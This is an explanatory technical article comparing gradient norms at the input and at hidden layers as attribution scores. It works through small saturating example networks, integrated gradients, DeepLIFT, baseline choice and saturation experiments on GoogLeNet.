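# Gradient norms as importance measures: input features compared with hidden representations in deep networks

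## What a gradient norm measures, at the input and inside the network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into scores, such as one for each class the image might belong to or one for each word that might come next. Attribution methods give each part of the input, or of the network's internal workings, a number for how much it matters to such a score. The gradient norm is one of the quickest of these numbers to compute. It is the length of the gradient, the vector of derivatives of the score with respect to the values in that part.

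Training also uses gradients, but it takes them with respect to the network's weights. Attribution takes them with respect to the data passing through the network. Each stage of that data, from the pixels or word vectors at the input to the activations of the last layer, has its own gradient norm. Norms at the input and at a hidden layer often give different importance rankings, and a little calculus shows why.

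### An encoder and a head

Cut the network at some layer. Everything before the cut is the encoder, which turns the input x into an intermediate representation h, the array of activations that the layer produces. Everything after the cut is the head, a function g that turns h into the output f:

x → h → f, with f(x) = g(h(x))

Leino, Sen and colleagues (2018) call such a cut a "slice" in *Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks*. The output f must be a single number. For a classifier, it is usually the logit of one class, which is the class's score before the softmax function turns scores into probabilities. A class probability can rise merely because the other classes' logits fall, so Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used logits in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* when they generated images to maximise a class's score.

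Both x and h come in parts. An input part xᵢ may be a pixel with its three colour values, or a token embedding, the vector that a language model looks up for each word or word fragment. A hidden part hₚ may be the activation vector at position p of the layer. The two scores are:

input gradient norm of part i: ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖

hidden gradient norm of part p: ‖∂f/∂hₚ‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of squares. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2017) gives the input score in this form and calls it sensitivity analysis. Other authors square the score, which doesn't change the ranking. Simonyan and colleagues instead took the largest absolute derivative among a pixel's colour channels, which can change the ranking. For example, a gradient of (3, −4) has length 5 and largest absolute entry 4, while (4.5, 0) has 4.5 for both, so the two rules rank them in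 opposite orders.

The normalised forms divide each norm by the total over all parts of the same layer, ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖ / Σⱼ‖∂f/∂xⱼ‖ at the input and ‖∂f/∂hₚ‖ / Σ_q‖∂f/∂h_q‖ inside, so that the scores add up to one. This is necessary for comparing layers because the raw hidden norm depends on an arbitrary choice of units. If every activation in h is multiplied by ten and the head first divides by ten, the network computes the same function and the pixel gradients don't change, but every hidden gradient shrinks to a tenth. Normalising cancels a uniform rescaling like this, but not one that stretches some positions more than others. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods, lists "implementation invariance" among the properties one might want in a score, meaning that two networks that compute the same function should get the same attributions.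 Input gradients have this property, but hidden gradients generally don't.

### The largest first-order change

Suppose that δ is a small change to one part, for instance to xᵢ. To first order, f changes by the dot product (∂f/∂xᵢ)·δ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality puts a ceiling on its size:

|(∂f/∂xᵢ)·δ| ≤ ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖ ‖δ‖

The two sides are equal when δ points along the gradient or directly against it. The norm is therefore the largest first-order change in f per unit of perturbation, and the same argument holds for hₚ. If the gradient is (3, −4), a step of length 0.01 along it raises f by about 0.05, and the opposite step lowers f by about the same amount. A step in the direction (4, 3) leaves f unchanged to first order. The norm is 5 whichever step is taken, so it measures sensitivity and has no sign.

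Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, derive the gradient's direction by finding the unit-length step that changes the class probability most. Real data may never vary along this worst-case direction. For example, a small step away from a token embedding generally produces a vector that corresponds to no word. The first-order estimate can also fail for slightly larger steps. In an example of saturation from *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), the function has gone flat and the gradient is zero, even though the input did change the output.

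### How the two gradients are linked

A change in xᵢ reaches f only through h, so the chain rule ties the two gradients together:

∂f/∂xᵢ = Σₚ (∂hₚ/∂xᵢ)ᵀ ∂f/∂hₚ

Each term is the head's sensitivity at position p, weighted by how strongly and in which direction xᵢ moves that position. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) expands the sum down to single connections, writing the derivative between two units as a sum over every path that joins them. Each path contributes the product of its weights and the slopes of its nonlinearities. These products can be positive or negative, so they can cancel. If one hidden unit rises as the input rises, another falls by the same amount, and the head adds the two, then both hidden gradients equal 1 while the input gradient is 0.

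The formula assumes that the cut blocks every path from input to output. If a connection skips the layer, the sum misses a term. In a transformer, the residual stream is the running vector at each token position to which every layer adds its output. Taken at all positions, it makes a complete cut, but a single attention head does not, because other paths bypass it.

Stack all the derivatives of h with respect to x into one matrix, the encoder's Jacobian J. The chain rule becomes ∇ₓf = Jᵀ∇ₕf, and a bound follows:

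‖∇ₓf‖ ≤ σₘₐₓ(J) · ‖∇ₕf‖

Here σₘₐₓ(J), the largest singular value of J, is the greatest factor by which J can stretch any vector. The bound gives only an upper limit on the input gradient's norm, which can be tiny even when the hidden gradient is large if the encoder barely moves h in the direction to which the head is sensitive. A small hidden gradient can also produce a large input gradient if the encoder amplifies changes in the input. The bound applies to whole gradients, so it does not determine which pixel or position ranks first.

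The input gradient measures the sensitivity of the entire network, while the hidden gradient measures only that of the part after h. The encoder affects the hidden gradient only by setting the point h(x) at which it is evaluated. Two encoders that map a photograph to the same h give identical hidden gradients for it, even if one is smooth and the other's output changes sharply when a pixel changes slightly.

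A single backward pass gives the gradients needed for both norms, because backpropagation works from the output through h to the input, computing the gradient at every layer. J takes much more computation. As *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) points out, backpropagation suits the derivatives of one output with respect to many inputs, whereas J has as many outputs as the layer has units.

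### Input features and internal states

In *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) distinguish feature attribution, which identifies the input features that matter to a prediction, from component attribution, which identifies the internal states that matter to it. They argue that separate research communities have used the same few techniques, including gradients, for both.

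A high score for a filter in a middle layer is harder to interpret than a heatmap of pixels, because somebody usually has to find out what the filter responds to first. Leino and colleagues did this for VGG16, an image classifier. They differentiated the network's score for "sports car" minus its score for "convertible" with respect to the feature maps (the activation grids of single filters) of a middle layer. They then traced the most influential map back to the pixels that drove it, which in most of their pictures showed the top of the car.

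The gradient method for scoring hidden units is older than the one for input features. In *Skeletonization*, Mozer and Smolensky (1988) wanted to trim unneeded units from a network. They defined a unit's relevance as the training error without the unit minus the training error with it. Measuring this directly requires running the whole training set again for every unit, so they approximated it. They multiplied the unit's output o by a gate α, which is 1 when the unit operates normally and 0 when it is removed, and estimated the relevance as −∂E/∂α at α = 1, where E is the training error. At that point, ∂E/∂α equals o · ∂E/∂o summed over the training examples. The earliest score of this family was therefore a signed product of gradient and activation rather than a norm, and it concerned training error instead of a single prediction.

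Their experiments also showed that relevance scores depend heavily on which error function is differentiated. In one small network, one hidden unit handled a rule that covered fifteen cases and another handled a single exception. With absolute error, the scores averaged 1.49 for the rule unit and 0.17 for the exception unit. With squared error, whose slope shrinks as the output nears its target, they were 0.029 and 0.033, which wrongly ranked the exception unit above the rule unit.

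On the input side, *Explaining Predictions of Non-Linear Classifiers in NLP* (2016) traces sensitivity analysis back to work from 1995. Baehrens and colleagues used the gradient of the class probability to explain individual predictions, for classifiers such as Gaussian processes. Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to deep image networks. They began with a linear model, where the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is approximately linear near any given image, with its gradient as the weights, so a pixel with a large derivative needs little change to affect the score a lot.

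### Sensitivity and contribution

f changes quickly when a part with a large gradient norm changes, but that part may still account for little of f's current value. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates the difference with a car detector, whose sensitivity scores show what would make the image more or less of a car, but not what makes it a car.

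Ancona and colleagues give the example of a linear model of an investor's capital after ten years, C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the sums placed in two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the second investment ranks far ahead. But if the investor put 100,000 into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributes 105,000 of the final capital and the second 10,000, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are correct, and the investor can use the gradient to decide where to put more money and the product of gradient and value to see where the final capital came from.

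Summing that product over the entries of a part gives the score called gradient times input. Montavon and colleagues show that the products add up to exactly f(x) in a network of rectified linear units (units that output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones unchanged) with no bias terms. In other networks, the sum only approximates f(x). Inside the network, multiplying the gradient by the activation, or by a change in the activation, gives signed scores related to the hidden gradient norm.

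A part's contribution is measured relative to a baseline, which can be the part's absence or some other value. Sarpong and Commey give the example f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1). The integrated gradients method averages gradients along a path from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies them by the difference between the two. It gives each input ½ when the baseline is (0, 0), but gives the first input 0 and the second 1 when the baseline is (1, 0). The plain gradient at (1, 1) is (1, 1) whatever the baseline. A gradient norm therefore doesn't require choosing a baseline, but it describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

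### Testing the scores

Attribution methods often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. *Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (2023) describes the reliability of gradient methods as contentious but notes that they are still widely used. The dispute is about faithfulness, which researchers check in several ways and which means how well the scores match what happens when the parts they score change.

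A removal test deletes a part and measures how far the output moves. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did this by covering parts of an image. Removing one part at a time is called leave-one-out. For hidden units, Leino and colleagues set activations to zero. On five ImageNet classes, the score of VGG16 fell faster when they removed the top-ranked units of a late layer than when they removed the top-ranked pixels. A ranking of units averaged over a whole class also worked almost as well as one made for each image, which was not true of pixels. However, one per cent of a late layer and one per cent of an image are hardly equal amounts of information, so the steeper fall alone does not show that hidden gradients are the more accurate score.

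A gradient describes the effect of small changes, so it only approximates the effect of removing a feature. To first order, setting xᵢ to zero lowers f by xᵢ·∂f/∂xᵢ, which is gradient times input. The gradient norm gives only an upper bound on the size of this change, ‖xᵢ‖ ‖∂f/∂xᵢ‖. Removal tests should therefore favour the product, and Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, found that they do. On 100 ImageNet images, they correlated several scores for hidden filters with the drop in the logit after removing each filter. Gradient times activation had a correlation of 0.92, and a signed average of hidden gradients along a path from a baseline had 0.487. Their own method, conductance, which tracks integrated gradients through each hidden unit, had 0.79. They warn that removing filters one by one is close to computing a discrete gradient, which favours gradient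 times activation.

Removing features to measure their importance has other weaknesses. Ancona and colleagues found that covering an image with small patches or large ones produced different maps, and only the large patches picked out the main subject. Removal also creates inputs unlike any in the training data. For example, if two features always agree in the data, deleting one produces a combination the network was never trained on.

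In a replacement test, the tester substitutes a part's value from another input instead of deleting the part. At the input, this may mean swapping one word for another. Inside the network, it means activation patching, in which the tester records an activation on a second input, inserts it into the run on the first, and lets the remaining layers compute as usual. The inserted value is one that the network really produces, but the result depends on which second input the tester picks.

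One way to test an importance measure is to build or find a task where the important parts are known beforehand. Mozer and Smolensky trained a network on four inputs, one of which predicted the output perfectly while two others only correlated with it. The connection weights (3.15, 1.23, 0.83 and −0.01) followed the correlations, but the relevance scores (0.46, −0.03, 0.01 and −0.02) were near zero for every input except the perfect predictor.

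In a harder case, Baehrens and colleagues studied a model that predicts whether a compound causes mutations from counts of 142 molecular substructures. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient over 4,512 test compounds, nine of the ten that chemists already knew to be toxic ranked near the top, with a mean rank of 19. Five known to counteract toxicity had a mean rank of 138. A norm would have removed the sign that separates these groups. The remaining toxic substructure ranked 81st. It occurred in very few compounds, and they concluded that the model had not had enough examples to learn it. If so, the low score correctly reflected the model's failure to learn that the substructure is toxic. Dhamdhere and colleagues call it notoriously hard to tell strange model behaviour from a bad importance score, and this problem especially affects tests against known answers.

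### Access to the model

Both norms require a backward pass through the head, and many users of AI systems cannot run one. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, separate white-box access, which includes weights, activations and gradients, from black-box access, where a user can only send inputs and study the outputs. Grey-box access, with some internal information, lies in between. For gradient norms it helps to split the grey area in two, which gives four levels:

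- **Weights:** the user can compute activations and gradients at any layer, and so both norms.
- **Activations without gradients:** the user can read hidden representations, but can only estimate sensitivity by changing inputs and comparing the results.
- **Embeddings only:** a service returns one vector for each text, whose movements the user can track as the text changes.
- **Text only:** the user sees written answers and is left with removal and replacement at the input.

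A service that also returns probabilities for its words gives slightly more access than the last level, since probabilities reveal changes too small to alter the text. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors should have black-box access as a minimum. Casper and colleagues consider that too little and describe what they call de facto white-box access, in which outsiders can run any computation on the model, including gradients, but cannot copy its weights.

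## A small network in which the two norms disagree

Two small networks show how a gradient norm can be large at one stage of a network and almost zero at another. Each network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, both set to 1, and one hidden value, h. Since x₁, x₂ and h are single numbers, the gradient norm for each is the absolute value of one derivative.

Network A: h = min(x₁ + x₂, 1), f = 2h

Network B: h = x₁ + x₂, f = sigmoid(4h)

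The sigmoid function, sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Network B's output is therefore a probability, and 4h is its logit.

### Flatness before the hidden value

In Network A the inputs sum to 2, the cap reduces this to h = 1, and f = 2. Raising x₁ to 1.01 makes the sum 2.01, but h stays at 1 and f at 2. The derivative of f with respect to each input is therefore 0. Raising h to 1.01 takes f to 2.02, so the derivative with respect to h is 2. The chain rule also gives 0 for the derivative with respect to x₁: ∂f/∂x₁ = ∂h/∂x₁ · ∂f/∂h = 0 · 2 = 0.

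Removing one input doesn't reveal its importance either. If x₁ drops to 0, the sum is 1, which still reaches the cap, so f remains 2. f falls to 0 only when both inputs do. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses almost the same network to show that saturation misleads both gradients and leave-one-out tests. The zeros correctly measure sensitivity, since either input is redundant while the other is present, and are misleading only as measures of contribution, because the two inputs together account for the whole output.

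The hidden gradient avoids the problem only because h comes after the cap. One step earlier, the gradient with respect to the hidden sum s = x₁ + x₂ is also 0. Dhamdhere and colleagues give a similar example, in which a hidden unit equal to 2x feeds a function capped at 1. At x = 1 the unit's gradient is zero, and so is its gradient times activation, although the output depends on x only through this unit.

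### Flatness after the hidden value

Network B has no cap before h, so h = 2 and the logit is 8. The output is p = sigmoid(8) ≈ 0.9997, where the sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p) ≈ 0.000335. The logit's derivative with respect to h is 4, so the output's derivative with respect to h is about 4 × 0.000335 ≈ 0.0013. Since h is a plain sum of the inputs, the output's derivative with respect to each input is also about 0.0013.

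| At the input (1, 1) | Network A | Network B, probability | Network B, logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 2 | 0.9997 | 8 |
| Gradient norm of each input | 0 | 0.0013 | 4 |
| Gradient norm of h | 2 | 0.0013 | 4 |
| Drop when one input becomes 0 | 0 | 0.018 | 4 |
| Drop when both inputs become 0 | 2 | 0.4997 | 8 |

Flatness before h therefore makes only the input gradient zero, while flatness after h makes both gradients zero. A steep encoder could compensate for a small hidden gradient, but not for one that is exactly zero. Real networks can be flat in several places at once. Image classifiers such as GoogLeNet saturate, and the softmax functions inside a transformer can too.

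Normalising the scores helps in Network B but not in Network A. In B, each input has half of the total norm whether f is the probability or the logit, because the sigmoid shrinks both derivatives by the same factor. In A, the total is zero, so the shares are undefined. Normalising also fails in B once the logit passes about 17, because the sigmoid then rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic and the usual formula p(1 − p) gives the sigmoid a gradient of exactly zero.

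### Logit or probability

Shrikumar and colleagues recommend explaining the logit. They consider an output sigmoid(x₁ + x₂) and measure contributions relative to the input (0, 0), where the output is 0.5. At (50, 0) the output is almost 1, and x₁ receives the whole increase of 0.5. At (100, 100) the output is also almost 1, and the two inputs receive 0.25 each. The score for x₁ is therefore half as large at (100, 100) as at (50, 0), even though x₁ adds twice as much to the logit.

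With several classes, the choice can also change the ranking of parts within a single input. If z_c is the logit of class c and p_c its probability, then

∇p_c = p_c (∇z_c − Σⱼ pⱼ∇zⱼ)

As p_c approaches 1, the sum approaches ∇z_c and the gradient vanishes. Before that point, subtracting the sum is useful because it removes evidence that also raises other classes' scores. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) illustrates this with Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients to weight the feature maps of a late layer. In a picture with a tiger cat and a boxer dog, the heatmap for the cat's logit also highlighted the dog. Using the probability instead of the logit can avoid this, although the paper describes the choice between them as still debated.

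Another weakness of logits is that their gradients can change while the probabilities stay the same, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Network B is equivalent to a two-class softmax with logits 4h and 0. Subtracting 4h from both gives 0 and −4h. The probabilities are the same for every input, but the gradient of the first logit with respect to h falls from 4 to 0. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates the same effect on an image classifier. Adding the same term to every logit, with its value dependent on a single position in the last pooling layer, strongly distorted the Grad-CAM heatmaps made from logits but left those made from probabilities unchanged. Shrikumar and colleagues subtract the mean contribution over all classes from each class's contribution, which cancels any such shared term. In the two-class version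 of Network B, the first logit minus the mean is 2h both before and after the change.

Taking the logarithm of the probability doesn't remove saturation. The gradient of log p is ∇p/p, which is still about 0.0013 at h in Network B. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) reports preliminary tests with Grad-CAM and a variant of it, in which log-probabilities rarely gave noticeably different results from plain probabilities. This is expected for ordinary Grad-CAM, because the two gradients differ only by a constant factor at a given input.

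The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), avoid both problems. In Network B they equal 4h, with a gradient of 4. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), which concerns the influence of training examples on language models, derives the general result that the gradient of log p with respect to the logits shrinks in proportion to 1 − p, while the gradient of the log-odds stays away from zero however confident the model is. Adding the same term to every logit doesn't change the log-odds, because they depend only on the probabilities. But changing the output doesn't remove flatness earlier in the network, so it can't restore the missing gradient in Network A. Since these choices produce different scores, Sarpong and Commey put the output being explained, such as a logit, a probability or a loss, first on their list of what attribution studies should report.

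### Integrated gradients

To recover the contributions in Network A, a method has to look beyond the flat region around (1, 1), as integrated gradients does. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* takes the path to be the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, so that input i scores:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

With a baseline of (0, 0), the line consists of the points (α, α), where the inputs sum to 2α. When α is below ½, the sum is below the cap and the output's derivative with respect to each input is 2. When α is above ½, both derivatives are 0. Each derivative therefore averages 1 along the line, and each input changes by 1, so each input receives a score of 1.

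The same method can score the hidden value h by multiplying the gradient at h by each small change in h as the input moves along the line, then adding up the products. In Network A, h rises from 0 to 1 over the first half of the line and then stays at 1. The gradient at h is 2 throughout, so h scores 2. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018), in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, proved that this calculation gives exactly the conductance that Dhamdhere and colleagues had defined by a formula that takes more computation.

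*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* justifies integrated gradients by listing axioms, or properties that a score should have. Under the sensitivity axiom, if the input and the baseline differ in only one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero score. Plain gradients violate this axiom in Network A. Moving from (0, 0) to (2, 0) changes only x₁ and raises f from 0 to 2, but the gradient at (2, 0) is zero. Integrated gradients gives x₁ a score of 2. Plain gradients do satisfy a companion axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature on which the function does not depend.

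Completeness requires the scores to add up to f(x) − f(x′). At (1, 1), the two inputs score 1 each and h scores 2, so each layer's total equals the rise in f from 0 to 2. This shared total makes the two layers' scores comparable, unlike the norms of 0 and 2.

Completeness can also be used to check the numerical result, because software approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points. Five equal steps, with the gradient taken at the end of each, give derivatives of 2, 2, 0, 0 and 0. Each input then scores 0.8, so the total is 1.6 instead of 2. With 25 steps, each input scores 0.96. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* reports that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5 per cent, and advises adding steps if they do not.

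Other paths between the same endpoints also satisfy completeness but may divide the credit differently. If x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ changes, x₁ reaches the cap alone, so it scores 2 and x₂ scores 0. The paper proves that the straight line is the only path that always gives equal scores to two interchangeable inputs with equal values and equal baselines.

Integrated gradients can still return zero for an input that would matter elsewhere. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) gives the example of a single rectified linear unit (ReLU) with the output ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2). This function stays at zero from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so both integrated scores are zero. The paper treats this as a failure, but the scores are correct by the standard of completeness because there is no change in output to attribute to the inputs. However, a zero score does not rule out an effect at larger inputs.

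### The choice of baseline

The scores for Network A at (1, 1) change with the baseline:

- From (0, 0), the scores are 1 and 1.
- From (0, ½), they are ⅔ and ⅓, because the inputs reach the cap a third of the way along the line.
- From (0, 1), they are 0 and 0, because the sum starts at the cap.

In each case the total equals the change in f.

For images, the usual baseline is a black picture. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* recommends a baseline that conveys no signal and for which the model's output is near zero, and suggests the all-zero embedding for text. But a black pixel doesn't differ from a black baseline, so its score is zero even if the model relies on its being black. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared baselines on 500 ImageNet images with the classifier ResNet18. On DiffID, where higher is better, integrated gradients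 scored 0.156 with a black baseline, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the image. Changing the baseline could therefore change the result of a comparison between attribution methods.

*FRInGe* (2026) describes several remedies, one of which is to average the scores over many baselines, typically drawn from the data. The scores then depend less on any single baseline, but they depend on the set chosen. Sarpong and Commey argue that such dependence is a fault only when researchers leave their baseline unstated or present their result as the only correct one. Shrikumar and colleagues nevertheless consider the lack of a baseline a limitation of plain gradients.

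### DeepLIFT and implementation invariance

Shrikumar and colleagues' method, DeepLIFT, handles saturation without following a path. It runs the network on the input and on a reference, or baseline, and compares the activations. Its Rescale rule replaces the slope of a nonlinearity in the ordinary backward pass with the ratio of the change in the nonlinearity's output to the change in its input. In Network A, with a reference of (0, 0), the sum changes by 2 and h by 1, so the ratio is ½. Each input changes by 1 and the next weight is 2, so each input scores 1 · ½ · 2 = 1, the same as under integrated gradients.

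A single backward pass is enough, but the result can depend on how the network computes its function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* makes this point with two networks whose outputs are equal for every input:

first network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

second network: ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

Both networks output 1 at (3, 1) and 0 at the reference (0, 0). In the first network, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1. The ratio of the output change to the input change is ½, so the Rescale rule gives the inputs scores of 1.5 and −0.5. In the second, the value entering the outer ReLU rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the scores are 2 and −1. Integrated gradients gives 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

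Integrated gradients therefore satisfies implementation invariance here and DeepLIFT does not, because the chain rule holds for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite changes. Sarpong and Commey's survey is inconsistent about DeepLIFT's Rescale rule. One of its tables lists the rule as implementation invariant, which this example disproves, while another lists the property as conditional.

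In practice, DeepLIFT's speed may matter more than this defect. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje tested hidden-unit scores on a classifier of handwritten digits. They reset the 10% of a layer's units furthest from their reference activations, then compared the actual change in the output with the change the scores predicted. In the second convolutional layer, the mean error was 146 for DeepLIFT with its default settings and 256 for integrated gradients with ten steps. DeepLIFT took 15 seconds and integrated gradients took 564, although they said better batching would narrow the gap. DeepLIFT's default settings include a further rule, RevealCancel, that treats positive and negative contributions separately. With the Rescale rule alone, its error was 255, about the same as integrated gradients.

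Multiplying a single gradient by the difference from the reference also gave an error of 255. Saturation evidently did little harm in that layer. The 2017 paper reached a similar conclusion for the pixels of digit images, but it warns against expecting the same elsewhere.

### Rescaling the hidden value

The hidden gradient norm of 2 in Network A depends, like any raw hidden norm, on the units of the activation. Rescaling by ten gives:

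h′ = 10 · min(x₁ + x₂, 1), f = 0.2h′

The function and its input gradients stay the same, but the hidden gradient norm is now 0.2. So a larger gradient norm at one layer than at another is not evidence that the layer with the larger norm matters more.

In a ReLU network, every hidden unit can be rescaled this way. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any positive number, and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, leaves the function unchanged (*Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, 2026). Each unit can have a different multiplier, so comparisons within a layer are unreliable too. For example, if f = 2h₁ + h₂ and both activations are 1, the gradients are 2 and 1, and the first unit has two thirds of the total. If we rescale only the first unit, multiplying its activation by ten, the gradients become 0.2 and 1, and its share falls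 to one sixth.

Rescaling does not change gradient times activation, because the activation grows by the same factor as the gradient shrinks. In Network A the product is 2 · 1 = 2 before the change and 0.2 · 10 = 2 after it. In the two-unit example the products remain 2 and 1. Multiplying the gradient by the standard deviation of the unit's activation over many inputs would work for the same reason. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026), a paper on pruning, shows that rescaling can change a ranking of hidden units by the variance of their activations, but not a ranking by that variance times the squared length of the outgoing weights.

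Unlike the gradient norm, the product of gradient and activation changes when a constant is added to the hidden value. Suppose Network A adds 5 to its hidden value and the next layer subtracts it again, so that h″ = h + 5 and f = 2(h″ − 5). The gradient is still 2, but the activation is now 6 and the product is 12. Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation from a baseline still gives 2 · (6 − 5) = 2, so that score does not change under either shifting or rescaling.

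Experiments by Dhamdhere and colleagues suggest that these differences matter in a large image classifier. They had to remove an average of only 3.7 filters with high conductance to change the network's prediction. Removing the ten filters ranked highest by averaged hidden gradients changed the prediction for only 5 of 100 images. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje attribute the poor results of averaged gradients to ignoring the scale of the activations, although conductance also weights each gradient by how the unit changes along the path.

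## GoogLeNet: saturation at the pixels and in the middle layers

Network A was designed to saturate, but in *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2016) found that saturation is also common in GoogLeNet, a trained image classifier. GoogLeNet has 22 layers and sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet. They scored each pixel by adding up the absolute derivatives of the top class's probability with respect to the pixel's three colour channels. This score is a gradient norm that uses a sum of absolute values instead of Euclidean length.

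For one photograph, GoogLeNet gave "reflex camera" a probability of 0.9938, but most of the high-gradient pixels lay to the left of the camera or above it. Blacking out those areas tested whether the network relied on them. The probability rose slightly, to 0.9966, so the prediction did not depend on them. In the altered image, most of the high-gradient pixels still lay off the camera.

As in Network B, a probability p near 1 makes the gradients tiny, because the softmax scales them by p(1 − p), which is about 0.006 here. But this factor is the same for every pixel, so it can't explain why the largest gradients fell on the background.

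### The scaling test

To see how widespread saturation was, Sundararajan and colleagues multiplied the pixel values of thirty randomly chosen ImageNet images by a number α, which they raised from 0 (a black image) to 1 (the original). They plotted the probability of the top class for each image. Every curve flattened as α grew, most of them by about α = 0.2. Some curves levelled off well below a probability of 1, and the logits flattened as well, so the softmax was not the only cause.

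They also computed the pixel scores at each value of α. At low α, the high-scoring pixels in the camera photograph lay on the camera and the gradients were large. As α increased, the region above the camera gained importance, while the average gradient fell almost to zero. They speculated that the network first recognises distinctive features and then adjusts its prediction using weaker ones. But each value of α is a separate run on a different image, so comparing them does not show the order of steps within a single run.

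Two other networks also saturated. In a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a biological target, the output flattened only between α = 0.9 and α = 1. A recurrent language model was tested on twenty passages by scaling the embeddings of ten words and measuring the probability of the next word. Nearly all the curves were flat around α = 1. When this model predicted "than" after "more" with a probability of 0.53, the plain gradient gave "more" a score of −0.0009, while integrated gradients gave it 0.66.

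A flat curve does not by itself prove that the gradient is small. By the chain rule, the slope of the curve is

d f(αx)/dα = x · ∇f(αx)

This is zero if the gradient is zero, but also if the gradient is perpendicular to x, because the positive and negative products then cancel. *IG2* (2024) similarly describes a saturated stretch as one where the gradient and the path point in dissimilar directions. Network A is flat in every direction at (1, 1), but the scaling test detects flatness in only one direction.

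In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) measured the norm of the logit gradient. In an example from Inception-v3, a later network in the GoogLeNet family, the norm spiked where the logit rose and stayed well above zero on the plateau. The near-zero gradients in the 2016 camera example are gradients of a probability, so the softmax factor had already shrunk them. The pixel gradient of a "saturated" classifier may therefore be large but point in directions largely unrelated to the image's overall intensity.

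### Activations that stop moving

Sundararajan and colleagues repeated the scaling test inside the network. For each of several layers, they measured the distance between the activations at α and those at full intensity, and the curves of distance against α flattened too. In mixed5b, the deepest of the convolutional blocks, the cosine distance was below 0.01 once α passed 0.6. They called this "really tiny" for a layer with 50,176 units. A cosine distance of 0.01 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle still differ by 14 per cent of their length. Cosine distance also ignores changes in length, but their plots of Euclidean distance flattened as well.

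Suppose that the activations h have stopped moving altogether as α grows. Then Jx = 0, where J is the encoder's Jacobian, and the chain rule gives

x · ∇ₓf = (Jx) · ∇ₕf = 0

The output is flat along the scaling path no matter how steep the head is, so the hidden gradient ∇ₕf can be large even though the input gradient has lost its component along x. The cap in Network A has a similar but stronger effect. The plots track activations rather than derivatives, so they don't show whether the hidden gradient is large. They also don't show that J is small in other directions, since changing a few pixels might move h a lot even when brightening the whole image does not.

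GoogLeNet's mixed5b block outputs a 7 × 7 grid of activations for each of its 1,024 filters. The network averages each filter's activations over the grid, then takes a weighted sum of the averages to get a class's logit. The hidden gradient, which is the derivative of that logit with respect to an activation in the grid, is therefore the class's weight for that filter divided by 49. It is the same at every α, so it can't saturate. But it is also the same for every image and at all 49 positions, so its norm can't show which part of a photograph mattered. Feature-map methods also need the activations to identify that part.

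Conductance depends on the encoder as well as the head. Dhamdhere and colleagues point out that a unit scores zero if changing the input does not change the unit's value, even if the head is sensitive to that unit. They tested several scores on GoogLeNet by selecting the filters each score ranked highest for a class and training small classifiers on those filters alone. Across four sets of five ImageNet classes, classifiers with ten filters were 82 per cent accurate when the filters were selected using conductance, 76 per cent using gradient times activation, 62 per cent using hidden gradients averaged along the scaling path, and 49 per cent using activations alone.

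### Do gradients fade after learning?

GoogLeNet is saturated yet accurate, which is surprising because earlier research had found that saturation stops networks from training well. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed that the gradients of important features are large early in training and fade only after the network has learned those features adequately, when the input lies far from the decision boundary. If so, the input gradient norm would be least informative about the features that a network has learned best.

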